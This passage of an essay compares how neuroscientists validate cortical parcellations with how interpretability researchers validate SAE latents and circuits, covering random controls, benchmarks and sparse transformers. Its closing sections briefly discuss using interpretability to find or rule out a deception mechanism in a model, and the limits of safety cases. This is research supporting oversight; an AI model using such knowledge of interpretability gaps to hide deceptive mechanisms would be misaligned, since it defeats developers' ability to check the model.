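To measure uniformity, Arslan and colleagues compared the connectivity profiles of all the places within a parcel and averaged their similarity. K-means produced the most uniform parcels in individual brains. Two standard atlases that follow the folds of the cortex did worst, below even the random and geometric maps.

Random maps do well on this test because places close together on the cortex tend to behave alike. *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance-controlled boundary coefficient* (Zhi, King and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a random map with 162 compact parcels, two places in the same parcel were on average 14.5 millimetres apart, compared with 25.5 millimetres for two places in neighbouring parcels. Places in the same parcel will therefore look more alike than places in neighbouring parcels, wherever the borders are. Smaller parcels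 shorten the average distance within a parcel, so a finer map looks more uniform without being any more accurate.

The distance-controlled boundary coefficient removes this advantage by comparing only pairs of places that are equally far apart. The researcher sorts the pairs by distance into bins, typically 1 millimetre wide. In each bin, the researcher calculates the average correlation for pairs inside one parcel and subtracts the average for pairs that lie across a border. If the difference in bin i is dᵢ, the coefficient is

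DCBC = Σ wᵢdᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to one and are proportional to

nᵢmᵢ / (nᵢ + mᵢ)

nᵢ is the number of pairs within parcels and mᵢ is the number across borders. A bin with 100 pairs of each kind gets a value of 50, while one with 190 pairs within parcels and 10 across borders gets 9.5, because an average over just 10 pairs is unreliable.

A random map should score zero, however many parcels it has. Zhi and colleagues checked this with artificial activity that varied smoothly and had no borders shared between simulated brains. When they ignored distance, a map of 1,002 random parcels gave correlations 0.544 higher for pairs of locations within a parcel than for pairs across borders. The difference fell to 0.009 when they sorted the pairs into bins by distance and compared pairs within each bin.

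They then scored published maps using scans of 24 people who performed a wide range of tasks. The results include the following.

| Map | Made from | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues, 7 networks | Resting connectivity | 0.127 |
| Yeo and colleagues, 17 networks | Resting connectivity | 0.102 |
| Glasser and colleagues, 360 areas | Several kinds of data | 0.048 |
| Destrieux atlas, 150 regions | Folds | 0.011 |
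| Desikan atlas, 70 regions | Folds | −0.022 |

The Desikan atlas, whose borders follow the folds of the cortex, scored significantly below zero. Places on opposite sides of its borders responded slightly more alike than equally distant places within a region, so folds are a poor guide to where responses change.

The low score for Glasser and colleagues' map is harder to interpret. Zhi and colleagues conclude that regions with uniform function often cross major anatomical landmarks. But Van Essen and Glasser deliberately draw borders through some such regions, as between the hand regions of areas 3b and 4. The coefficient corrects for distance but still gives uniform units higher scores, so it can't show whether units should be uniform. In the task data, the difference between pairs within parcels and pairs across borders also grew with distance, which Zhi and colleagues say could give coarser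 maps a small advantage.

The coefficient also requires a partition, in which each place belongs to exactly one region. *A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets* uses the coefficient as its main criterion, but first has to assign each place to its most probable region. The coefficient therefore evaluates a map with gradual transitions by sharp borders that its makers never claimed.

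### Does the division predict something new?

A map of resting connectivity can be tested against cells, myelin or activity during tasks, as long as its makers did not use them to draw it. Arslan and colleagues found that, among the group maps, Glasser and colleagues' map overlapped best overall with Brodmann's areas. But they note that its makers had used the anatomical literature to draw its borders, so the overlap is weak evidence that the map is right.

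Overlap scores can also favour maps with small, even parcels. In individual brains, random maps and the connectivity method that favours even parcels had the best overlap with Brodmann's areas at most sizes, and with heavily myelinated cortex at every size. Arslan and colleagues warn that evenly sized parcels are easier to match to a target. Their scoring also counted several parcels as one if each lay mostly within the same area. Small, even parcels can be combined into almost any shape, so the good overlap does not show that the random borders were in the right places.

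Arslan and colleagues also tried to predict people's sex from the connections between parcels. Two maps, Glasser and colleagues' and one made by clustering, gave 86 per cent accuracy. Most maps with more than 150 parcels gave over 70 per cent, and atlases based on the brain's folds did about as well as maps fitted to the scans. Arslan and colleagues suggest using any available map for simple analyses of healthy people, because the choice has little effect. Constable likewise reports that the choice of map matters little for predicting behaviour. Successful prediction shows that a map keeps useful information, but gives little evidence that its borders are in the right place.

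Zhi and colleagues' result for the maps by Yeo and colleagues is more informative, because the maps came from scans of people at rest, yet their borders fell where responses changed during tasks in other people. However, both kinds of scan depend on blood flow, so the blood supply could create the same border in both. Agreement with recordings from neurons or with stained tissue would be more independent evidence.

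In a neural network, researchers can test a proposed unit by changing it and checking whether the model responds as they predicted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that tests several methods this way. A researcher first proposes a variable that the model might use, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and selects the units that seem to represent it. The researcher then gives those units the values they would have had for a different question. If the units carry the variable, the model's answer should change in the predicted way. Part of the test set is private, so researchers can't tune their methods to it.

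SAE latents did no better on this test than the ordinary coordinates of the model's activations. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples where the researcher has already specified the variable. This supervision gives it a large advantage, because an SAE is trained without information about which variable will matter. A latent could also be a genuine unit of the model and still fail, if the model doesn't use the variable the researcher proposed. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that SAE latents are more useful for studying a model than its ordinary coordinates.

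For circuits, Mueller and colleagues measure how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit recovers:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the strength of the model's preference for one answer over another, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. If m is 2.5 for C, 3 for N and 0.5 for ∅, the difference between N and ∅ is 2.5, and the circuit recovers 2 of it, or 80 per cent. The benchmark calculates f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's edges, and combines the results, so a method can't come out ahead by being tested only at a size that suits it.

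*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports better scores from a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and leaving out parts with unstable contributions improved the scores for circuits. For variables, methods that used nonlinear transformations did substantially better than those that used linear ones. That improvement is ambiguous, because a sufficiently flexible transformation can make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't.

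### Does the division beat a random one?

A fair random map should have parcels of about the same size and shape as the real one. Arslan and colleagues therefore projected each group map onto a sphere and rotated it to 1,000 random positions. If the original map's parcels are more uniform than those of at least 950 rotated copies, its borders probably follow something in the data. The atlases based on folds did no better than their rotated copies, and neither did several maps made partly or wholly from connectivity.

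One of those maps, a 333-region map that Evan Gordon and others published in 2016, was no more uniform than its rotated copies, but it was among the best published maps on a score that also measures how much neighbouring regions differ. It also did well on Zhi and colleagues' coefficient, with 0.088 on the task data. A map can beat random maps on one score but not on another, because it can have clear differences across its borders without having especially uniform regions.

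Researchers can also run the method on a system in which there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive on each, about 5,000 will seem to respond even if none does.

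*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and gives an example from BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations, but it would not remove another result, that a simple classifier could predict the reviews' sentiment from the activations. The classifier can do this because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, even though it does not compute sentiment.

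The paper recommends repeating an analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network beats all of B random versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 5 per cent. Researchers can randomise all the weights, only one block, or the directions of the activations, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described what activated each latent, and the researchers tested whether the description was good enough to identify the right words in new examples. This roughly corresponds to testing whether a parcel is uniform, because a latent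 scores well if everything that activates it has something in common.

In the largest model, latents from the trained and random networks had similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model new random numbers in place of each word every time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore depended on consistent patterns in the text, but not necessarily on anything the network had learned.

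They suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in text. Suppose an input x is the sum of a few directions, written x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each feature is present and D holds the directions. Multiplying x by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the list z is the same and still mostly zeros. An SAE could recover the features even though the network has done nothing useful with them. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU, but in small experiments random networks with ReLU seemed to preserve this structure and may even have strengthened it.

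The one clear difference Heap and colleagues found was that latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. A latent for a single word is easy to describe, just as a small parcel is likely to be uniform. Their results show that a high average description score is weak evidence that an SAE has found learned features, though they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

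Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and randomise the SAE, which is closer to drawing random parcels on a real brain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on descriptions, detecting properties of text, and editing a model's behaviour, according to Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). If so, good results on those tests do not show that training found better units than random ones.

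### Testing the tests

Chanin's paper examines six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He checked whether each score stayed the same when he repeated it on the same SAE, whether it rose as an SAE trained, and whether it distinguished between SAEs. An arbitrary score could pass some of these checks if its results were repeatable, as the geometric maps were. Chanin therefore also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, and compared three of the scores with how well SAEs had recovered those features.

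Two scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. For spurious correlation removal, the researcher starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on texts in which every doctor is a man, then deletes the latents most closely associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation, the researcher deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is high if this harms that classifier but not classifiers for related categories.

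Chanin built a perfect SAE for the artificial data from its known features. The spurious correlation removal test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64). Scores on the other test, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with recovery at its usual setting. On a real language model, scores on both tests fell during training when 500 latents were deleted, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends using neither test.

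Sparse probing did better. It tests whether a simple classifier can detect a property, such as the language of a text, from a few latents. For features the SAEs had room to learn, its scores' correlation with recovery ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. But on the easiest tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 99 per cent when the classifier could use 16 latents, even though some SAEs had recovered the features much better than others. The most reliable score came from a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

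Even good scores often failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those 7 measured how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, which does not show whether its latents are the right units. On several of the other measurements, a different variant scored best with each seed. Someone who trained each variant only once could easily conclude that one design was better when the difference was due to chance.

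These are convincing reasons to distrust the two failed scores, since a score that penalises a perfect answer is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. The evidence for the better scores is more limited, because the artificial activations are sums of straight directions and a score that works on them may not work if a real network uses curved features. Chanin also acknowledges that nobody can be certain any of the scores is correct without knowing a language model's true features.

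### Real boundaries or useful ones?

Given good enough data, a division that follows real boundaries should recur and do better than random divisions, but a division that is merely convenient can do the same. If the units are uniform, that mainly shows that a researcher can safely average the measurements within each one. A researcher has the best chance of showing that a boundary is real by using it to predict something independent of the data that produced it. If a map made from connections also predicts where the cells change, and does so better than rotated copies of itself, the agreement needs an explanation, because there is no reason for an arbitrary line to fall there. Glasser and colleagues used similar reasoning when they required two measurements to agree, but because they used those measurements to make their map, they need another one to test it.

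The random control matters even for a successful prediction. When Johansen-Berg and colleagues divided a region of the frontal lobe by its connections, the two parts matched the areas active during finger tapping and counting. Cutting the region into a front half and a back half might have given the same result. The connections did form two separate groups, which is evidence for a border, but a comparison with the simple cut would show how much the connections add to the prediction.

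In a network, the strongest evidence of this kind comes from interventions that researchers did not use to find the units. If changing a unit has the predicted effect on new inputs, and changing random directions by the same amount does not, the unit has a causal role. It may not be the only valid unit, because a different set of units could pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than false positives, since neither more data nor a random control can remove it. More varied interventions can rule out some alternatives. When several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, that would mean reporting all 85 circuits.

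## Which of neuroscience's partial solutions could work for neural networks?

Neuroscientists have no single correct map of the cortex, but they have found ways to work without one. Six of these have rough counterparts in interpretability. Researchers mostly developed the network methods for their own reasons, so these are analogies, and some fit better than others. Interpretability researchers can also train a network whose parts are easier to separate, an option neuroscientists lack.

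### Trusting only the borders that several criteria share

Glasser and colleagues accepted a border only where at least two measurements changed together. *Topographic organization of the cerebral cortex and brain cartography* (Eickhoff, Constable and Yeo, 2018) describes two limits of this approach. The first is that a strict version of it can exclude real borders. In the early visual cortex, researchers have marked the receptors for different chemical signals on neighbouring slices of the same brain, so differences between people cannot explain a mismatch. The borders they found in the receptors usually lie very close to borders in the cell structure. But each border shows up in only some of the receptors, and Eickhoff and colleagues think that probably no border appears in every measurement.

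The other limit is that two measurements may reflect the same property of the tissue, in which case their agreement reduces noise but adds no evidence from a second property. Eickhoff and colleagues say that too little is known about how the measurements relate to one another to rule this out.

Evidence about features can also be redundant. An SAE learns its latents from activations alone, so what activates a latent and how well it helps to rebuild the activations are closely related evidence. A latent's effect on the model's output is more independent evidence, because standard SAE training doesn't use it. A researcher could accept a latent only if changing it has the effect its description predicts. The results so far are discouraging, since SAE latents did no better than ordinary coordinates on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

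Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested whether it helps to learn features from what a layer does as well as from its output. They trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known directions. They then tested how well two methods recovered these directions. An SAE trained only on the output found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the real ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the layer's input, reached 0.71.

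The test favours the transcoder, because its formula is almost the same as this unusual layer's. Both methods also had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Even with these advantages, the transcoder reached a similarity of only 0.71, which would mean an error of about 45 degrees if every direction were equally far off.

### Publishing probabilities instead of lines

The Julich-Brain atlas shows how likely each place in the brain is to belong to a given area. It combines maps of the cell structure of ten postmortem brains in a common space (Wang, Eichert and colleagues, 2025, *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization*). If a place falls in an area in seven of the ten brains, its probability of belonging to that area is 70 per cent. Unlike Brodmann's map, the atlas lets readers see which borders are uncertain.

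Ten brains is a small sample, however, so a count of seven out of ten is compatible with a true share of about 40 to 89 per cent. A low probability may mean that people differ or that the researchers aligned the brains badly. The atlas also doesn't cover the whole cortex, and it cannot show whether cell structure is the right criterion. Researchers who need separate areas still have to turn the probabilities back into boundaries.

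The corresponding number for a latent is the share of training runs in which it reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated this for SAEs trained on GPT-2. About half to four-fifths of the latents were stable, depending on the design.

The two probabilities mean different things. Brains vary from person to person, but SAEs trained on the same network vary only because of the training. The share of SAEs in which a latent appears therefore shows how firmly the method and data determine it, and a low share does not mean that the network lacks the structure behind it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, for example, a consensus list of stable latents would omit most of the features that lay in a common plane, although the plane was real. It would be better to report how often the plane reappears as well as how often each direction does.

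Agreement between different SAE designs would be a stricter test than agreement between seeds, but harder to achieve. If Hindupur and colleagues are right that each design can isolate only certain arrangements of concepts, a real feature may appear in one design and never in another.

### Combining small building blocks

Eickhoff and colleagues propose a unit called a "neurobiological atom", which performs only one operation and behaves as a unit in all relevant measurements. Researchers can combine atoms into larger units. For example, the hand and face regions of the motor cortex might be separate atoms. One researcher could then group them into area 4, while another could group the hand regions of several areas, and neither would have to reject the other's map.

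Nobody has a list of these atoms. Eickhoff and colleagues leave open how large the atoms are and whether they are the same size throughout the brain. They warn that laying several maps over each other and treating every resulting piece as an atom could produce an extremely high number of false ones. If an error puts the same border a millimetre apart in two maps, the strip between the two lines would count as an atom.

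Nested dictionaries are a partial counterpart. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE, whose name comes from the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. An ordinary SAE only has to rebuild the activations x from its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild them from smaller parts of it, so training reduces the sum

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, for several values of m. As before, the SAE must also keep most latents inactive.

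This discourages feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on a word that a more specific latent covers. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for words that start with L, but only a larger one has a latent for "lion". The smallest dictionary has to represent "lion" without the specific latent, so its error grows if the general latent stays inactive. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption than in standard SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction.

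Atoms are the smallest pieces, and researchers merge them into larger units. In a Matryoshka SAE, by contrast, the general latents usually come first and later ones add detail, so merging the specific latents won't necessarily reproduce the general ones. The researcher also chooses the dictionary sizes in advance. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test with Matryoshka versions of the SAE and the transcoder, the SAE still recovered the real neurons less well.

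### Replacing borders with gradients

A gradient gives each place in the cortex a position on a continuous scale. Researchers measure how similar every pair of places is, then look for a scale on which similar places lie close together. When they compare places by functional connectivity, the main scale runs from sensory and motor cortex to the default mode network, which is less active during many tasks that demand attention to the outside world.

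Wang, Eichert and colleagues combined gradients with areas. They scanned ten adults three times each and calculated five gradients from each of three kinds of data: tissue structure, fibre tracing and functional connectivity. Places within the same area of the Julich-Brain atlas were much more alike than places in different areas, so borders are still useful alongside gradients.

Gradients also miss much of the variation. The five for tissue structure accounted for 31 per cent of it, and those for fibre tracing for only 18 per cent. A sharp border can look like a steep slope on a continuous scale. Areas with a better fMRI signal also tended to appear more distinctive (a correlation of 0.66), so the scanner may have produced some of the pattern.

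The counterpart of a brain gradient in a neural network is a curve, such as the circle for the days of the week. An input can be described by its position on the curve instead of by a list of the latents it activates. The analogy is loose, because a brain gradient orders places in the tissue, while a curve in a language model orders inputs. Still, Bhalla and colleagues found that such curves can affect a model's output. Curves that nobody has thought of in advance are harder to find.

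A feature can also vary continuously along a single direction. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinate whose size shows how deeply a list in computer code is nested inside other lists. The label "nested list" would not fully explain this coordinate, because the model also uses its size.

### Repeating an analysis under several maps

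*Parcellation influence on the connectivity‐based structure–function relationship in the human brain* (Messé, 2019) measured how closely functional connectivity follows the nerve fibres traced in 94 young adults, repeating the analysis with 144 brain maps. The two were significantly correlated on every map, but the correlation weakened as the number of regions rose. Finer maps were better, however, for matching a person's fibres to the same person's functional connectivity.

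For each map, Messé also made 20 random maps with the same number of regions, which gave results quite close to those of the published maps. Messé concludes that the choice of map for such analyses is probably a matter of convenience. This is reassuring for researchers who only want to know whether fibres and activity are related, but it does not help anyone choose between maps. Distance could explain much of that relationship whichever map is used, because nearby regions tend to have more fibres between them and more similar activity.

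Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did something similar for circuits. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs and extracted three kinds of circuit from them. They then compared an ordinary model's circuits with those of a model in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The two models seemed to share many of their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but some heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

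Ties can make two models look more similar than they are. If the same 30 heads tie for ten places in both models, a program that always picks the lowest-numbered heads will choose the same ten in each. If it picked at random, the models would share about three. The extra overlap comes only from the numbering of the heads, which is arbitrary.

Another of Sheng and Fu's findings was more robust. They gave models different early training before a final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and ranked these training conditions by the relative size of the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same in repeated searches for the smallest kind of circuit. For the other two kinds, it stayed the same when they changed how they represented the attention heads. Researchers can therefore sometimes trust a comparison between circuits even if they can't say exactly which parts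 belong to each one. Checking whether a finding holds across methods takes less work than finding the right units, and researchers could do it routinely. However, all the methods may share an error, in which case a false result would pass the check too.

### Choosing by purpose, or retiring a unit

In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) argue that researchers should judge a concept by the goal it serves. They suggest retiring a concept if it persistently fails at its central goal, and replacing it only if the goal is still worth pursuing and the new concept avoids the old one's problems.

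Their example is the cortical column. In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons stacked vertically in a cat's touch cortex respond to similar stimuli. Other researchers extended the idea, hoping that the column was a building block that performs the same computation throughout the cortex. Haueis and Margulies describe three problems that have lasted for decades:

- Responses change abruptly about every half a millimetre, but stained tissue shows no matching borders. Mountcastle then proposed much narrower "minicolumns", but most of their connections turned out to lead well outside them.
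- Many areas are not organised in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, the maps of sound often occupy only some of the layers.
- Columns vary between and within species. Many animals have separate columns for the left and right eye, but about 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys studied lacked them.

Haueis and Margulies conclude that the column has failed as a universal building block, though it remains useful for other purposes, such as testing new scanning techniques. Researchers who still want a building block could use the "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of connections between types of neuron, with no fixed boundary. They don't yet know whether all mammals share this pattern.

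The same reasoning can apply to SAE latents. If the goal is to list all of a network's own features, latents have problems like the column's, because they change with the SAE's seed, design and dictionary size. But researchers worked on columns for about seventy years, and SAEs for language models are only a few years old. Haueis and Margulies do not say how long a failure must last before it counts as persistent. Peng and colleagues' evidence for a common core of features is a reason not to give up on the goal yet.

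Researchers can decide sooner if their goal is practical. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAEs lower priority, after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) now lists "pragmatic" interpretability, which focuses on tasks that stand in for safety goals, as one of six research directions. It distinguishes this from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of mechanisms.

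A practical test can provide an agreed standard for comparing units that otherwise have none, but it gives less evidence about whether a unit is real. If researchers switch from explaining networks to detecting bad requests, they can succeed without having explained the networks.

### Training networks to have separable parts

Neuroscientists have to study the brain as they find it, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the network to spread a property over many neurons.

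They tested the models on 20 simple choices in Python code, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the text has to end. The circuit's main components have 41 connections, and 32 of them play no part in this task, so the circuit is not completely separate from the rest of the network.

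Other researchers have used these models to study even smaller units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. The researchers tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. If the rule was right, the first step should repair most of the damage and the second should repair little. In two sparse models, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Even in the sparse models, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters and does not explain what it computes.

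Researchers can also limit activity instead of weights. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, descriptions of the neurons identified the right texts 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50 per cent for guessing.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with models that were already trained. They gave every link between two positions in the text a gate, which opens with a probability that depends on the query qᵢ and key kⱼ:

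P(open) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error close to a chosen limit. In GPT-2, 0.22 per cent of the links stayed open, or fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent stayed open.

The three approaches have very different costs.

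| What is sparse | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability |
| Neuron activity | More accurate descriptions of neurons | Eight times as many neurons for the same prediction error |
| Attention | Circuits with up to 100 times fewer connections | Extra training and a slightly higher prediction error |

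Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to ever be as efficient as ordinary ones, so they consider training a leading model this way infeasible. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse attention takes much less compute, but it makes only part of the network easier to understand, because the training does not separate the functions of the model neurons.

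### Do the findings carry over to ordinary models?

The best evidence that ordinary models share mechanisms with weight-sparse ones comes from a prediction. The weight-sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close the list wrongly. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that both kinds of model use an average, although different mechanisms can have the same weakness.

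Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The same method had a weaker effect in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The bridges show that the two models' signals correspond, but the sparse model could compute its signal differently from the ordinary model.

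Sheng and Fu's results are less encouraging. When they compared connections instead of attention heads, the ordinary and sparse models' circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random circuits would. But Chen and colleagues found circuits within a single model that shared few connections, so low overlap does not prove that two models work differently. Sheng and Fu's sparse model also kept a quarter of its weights, making it much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models.

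Developers could avoid this problem by using the sparse model in place of the original. They would then not have to show that an explanation of the sparse model also holds for the original. This is impractical for weight-sparse models, but it may be possible for models like the ones Draye and colleagues modified, which kept most of their abilities.

### Several maps, or one complete map?

Haueis and Margulies allow that several concepts can be valid at once if they serve different goals. For example, visual area V4 is in the middle of the brain's hierarchy if researchers rank areas by the complexity of the information they represent, but near the top if they rank areas by their centrality in the network of connections. This pluralism suits much of interpretability, since one researcher may want to edit a fact and another to detect a topic.

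Safety claims are harder to reconcile with pluralism. Researchers can show that a model contains a mechanism for deception with a single map that reveals it, but to rule one out, they need to know that their maps left out nothing important. AI Frontiers argues that any explanation short enough for people to understand will leave out the unusual cases, where risks often arise. Barez and colleagues similarly list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

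The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to every short explanation. Gao and colleagues' simple account of the bracket circuit led them to an unusual case in which the model fails. However, their model was small and the task was easy, and they admit that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

Researchers are less likely to miss a feature if they use several maps with different gaps. If three maps each omit 30 per cent of the important features, and the gaps are independent, only 2.7 per cent of the features will be missing from all three. But if researchers made all three maps from the same texts, any feature that never appears in those texts will be missing from every map. Using several maps therefore helps most when researchers vary the data and the method as well as the random seed.

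Researchers can also estimate how often their maps fail. If they check 10,000 random requests and the known parts explain the model's behaviour every time, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could still behave in unexplained ways up to 300 times daily. The estimate wouldn't hold for requests from people who deliberately search for ones that cause harm.

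Gao and colleagues suggest the more limited goal of training a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. They think this could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A smaller set of tasks would be easier to explain thoroughly, but developers would still need separate evidence about how the model behaves on other tasks.
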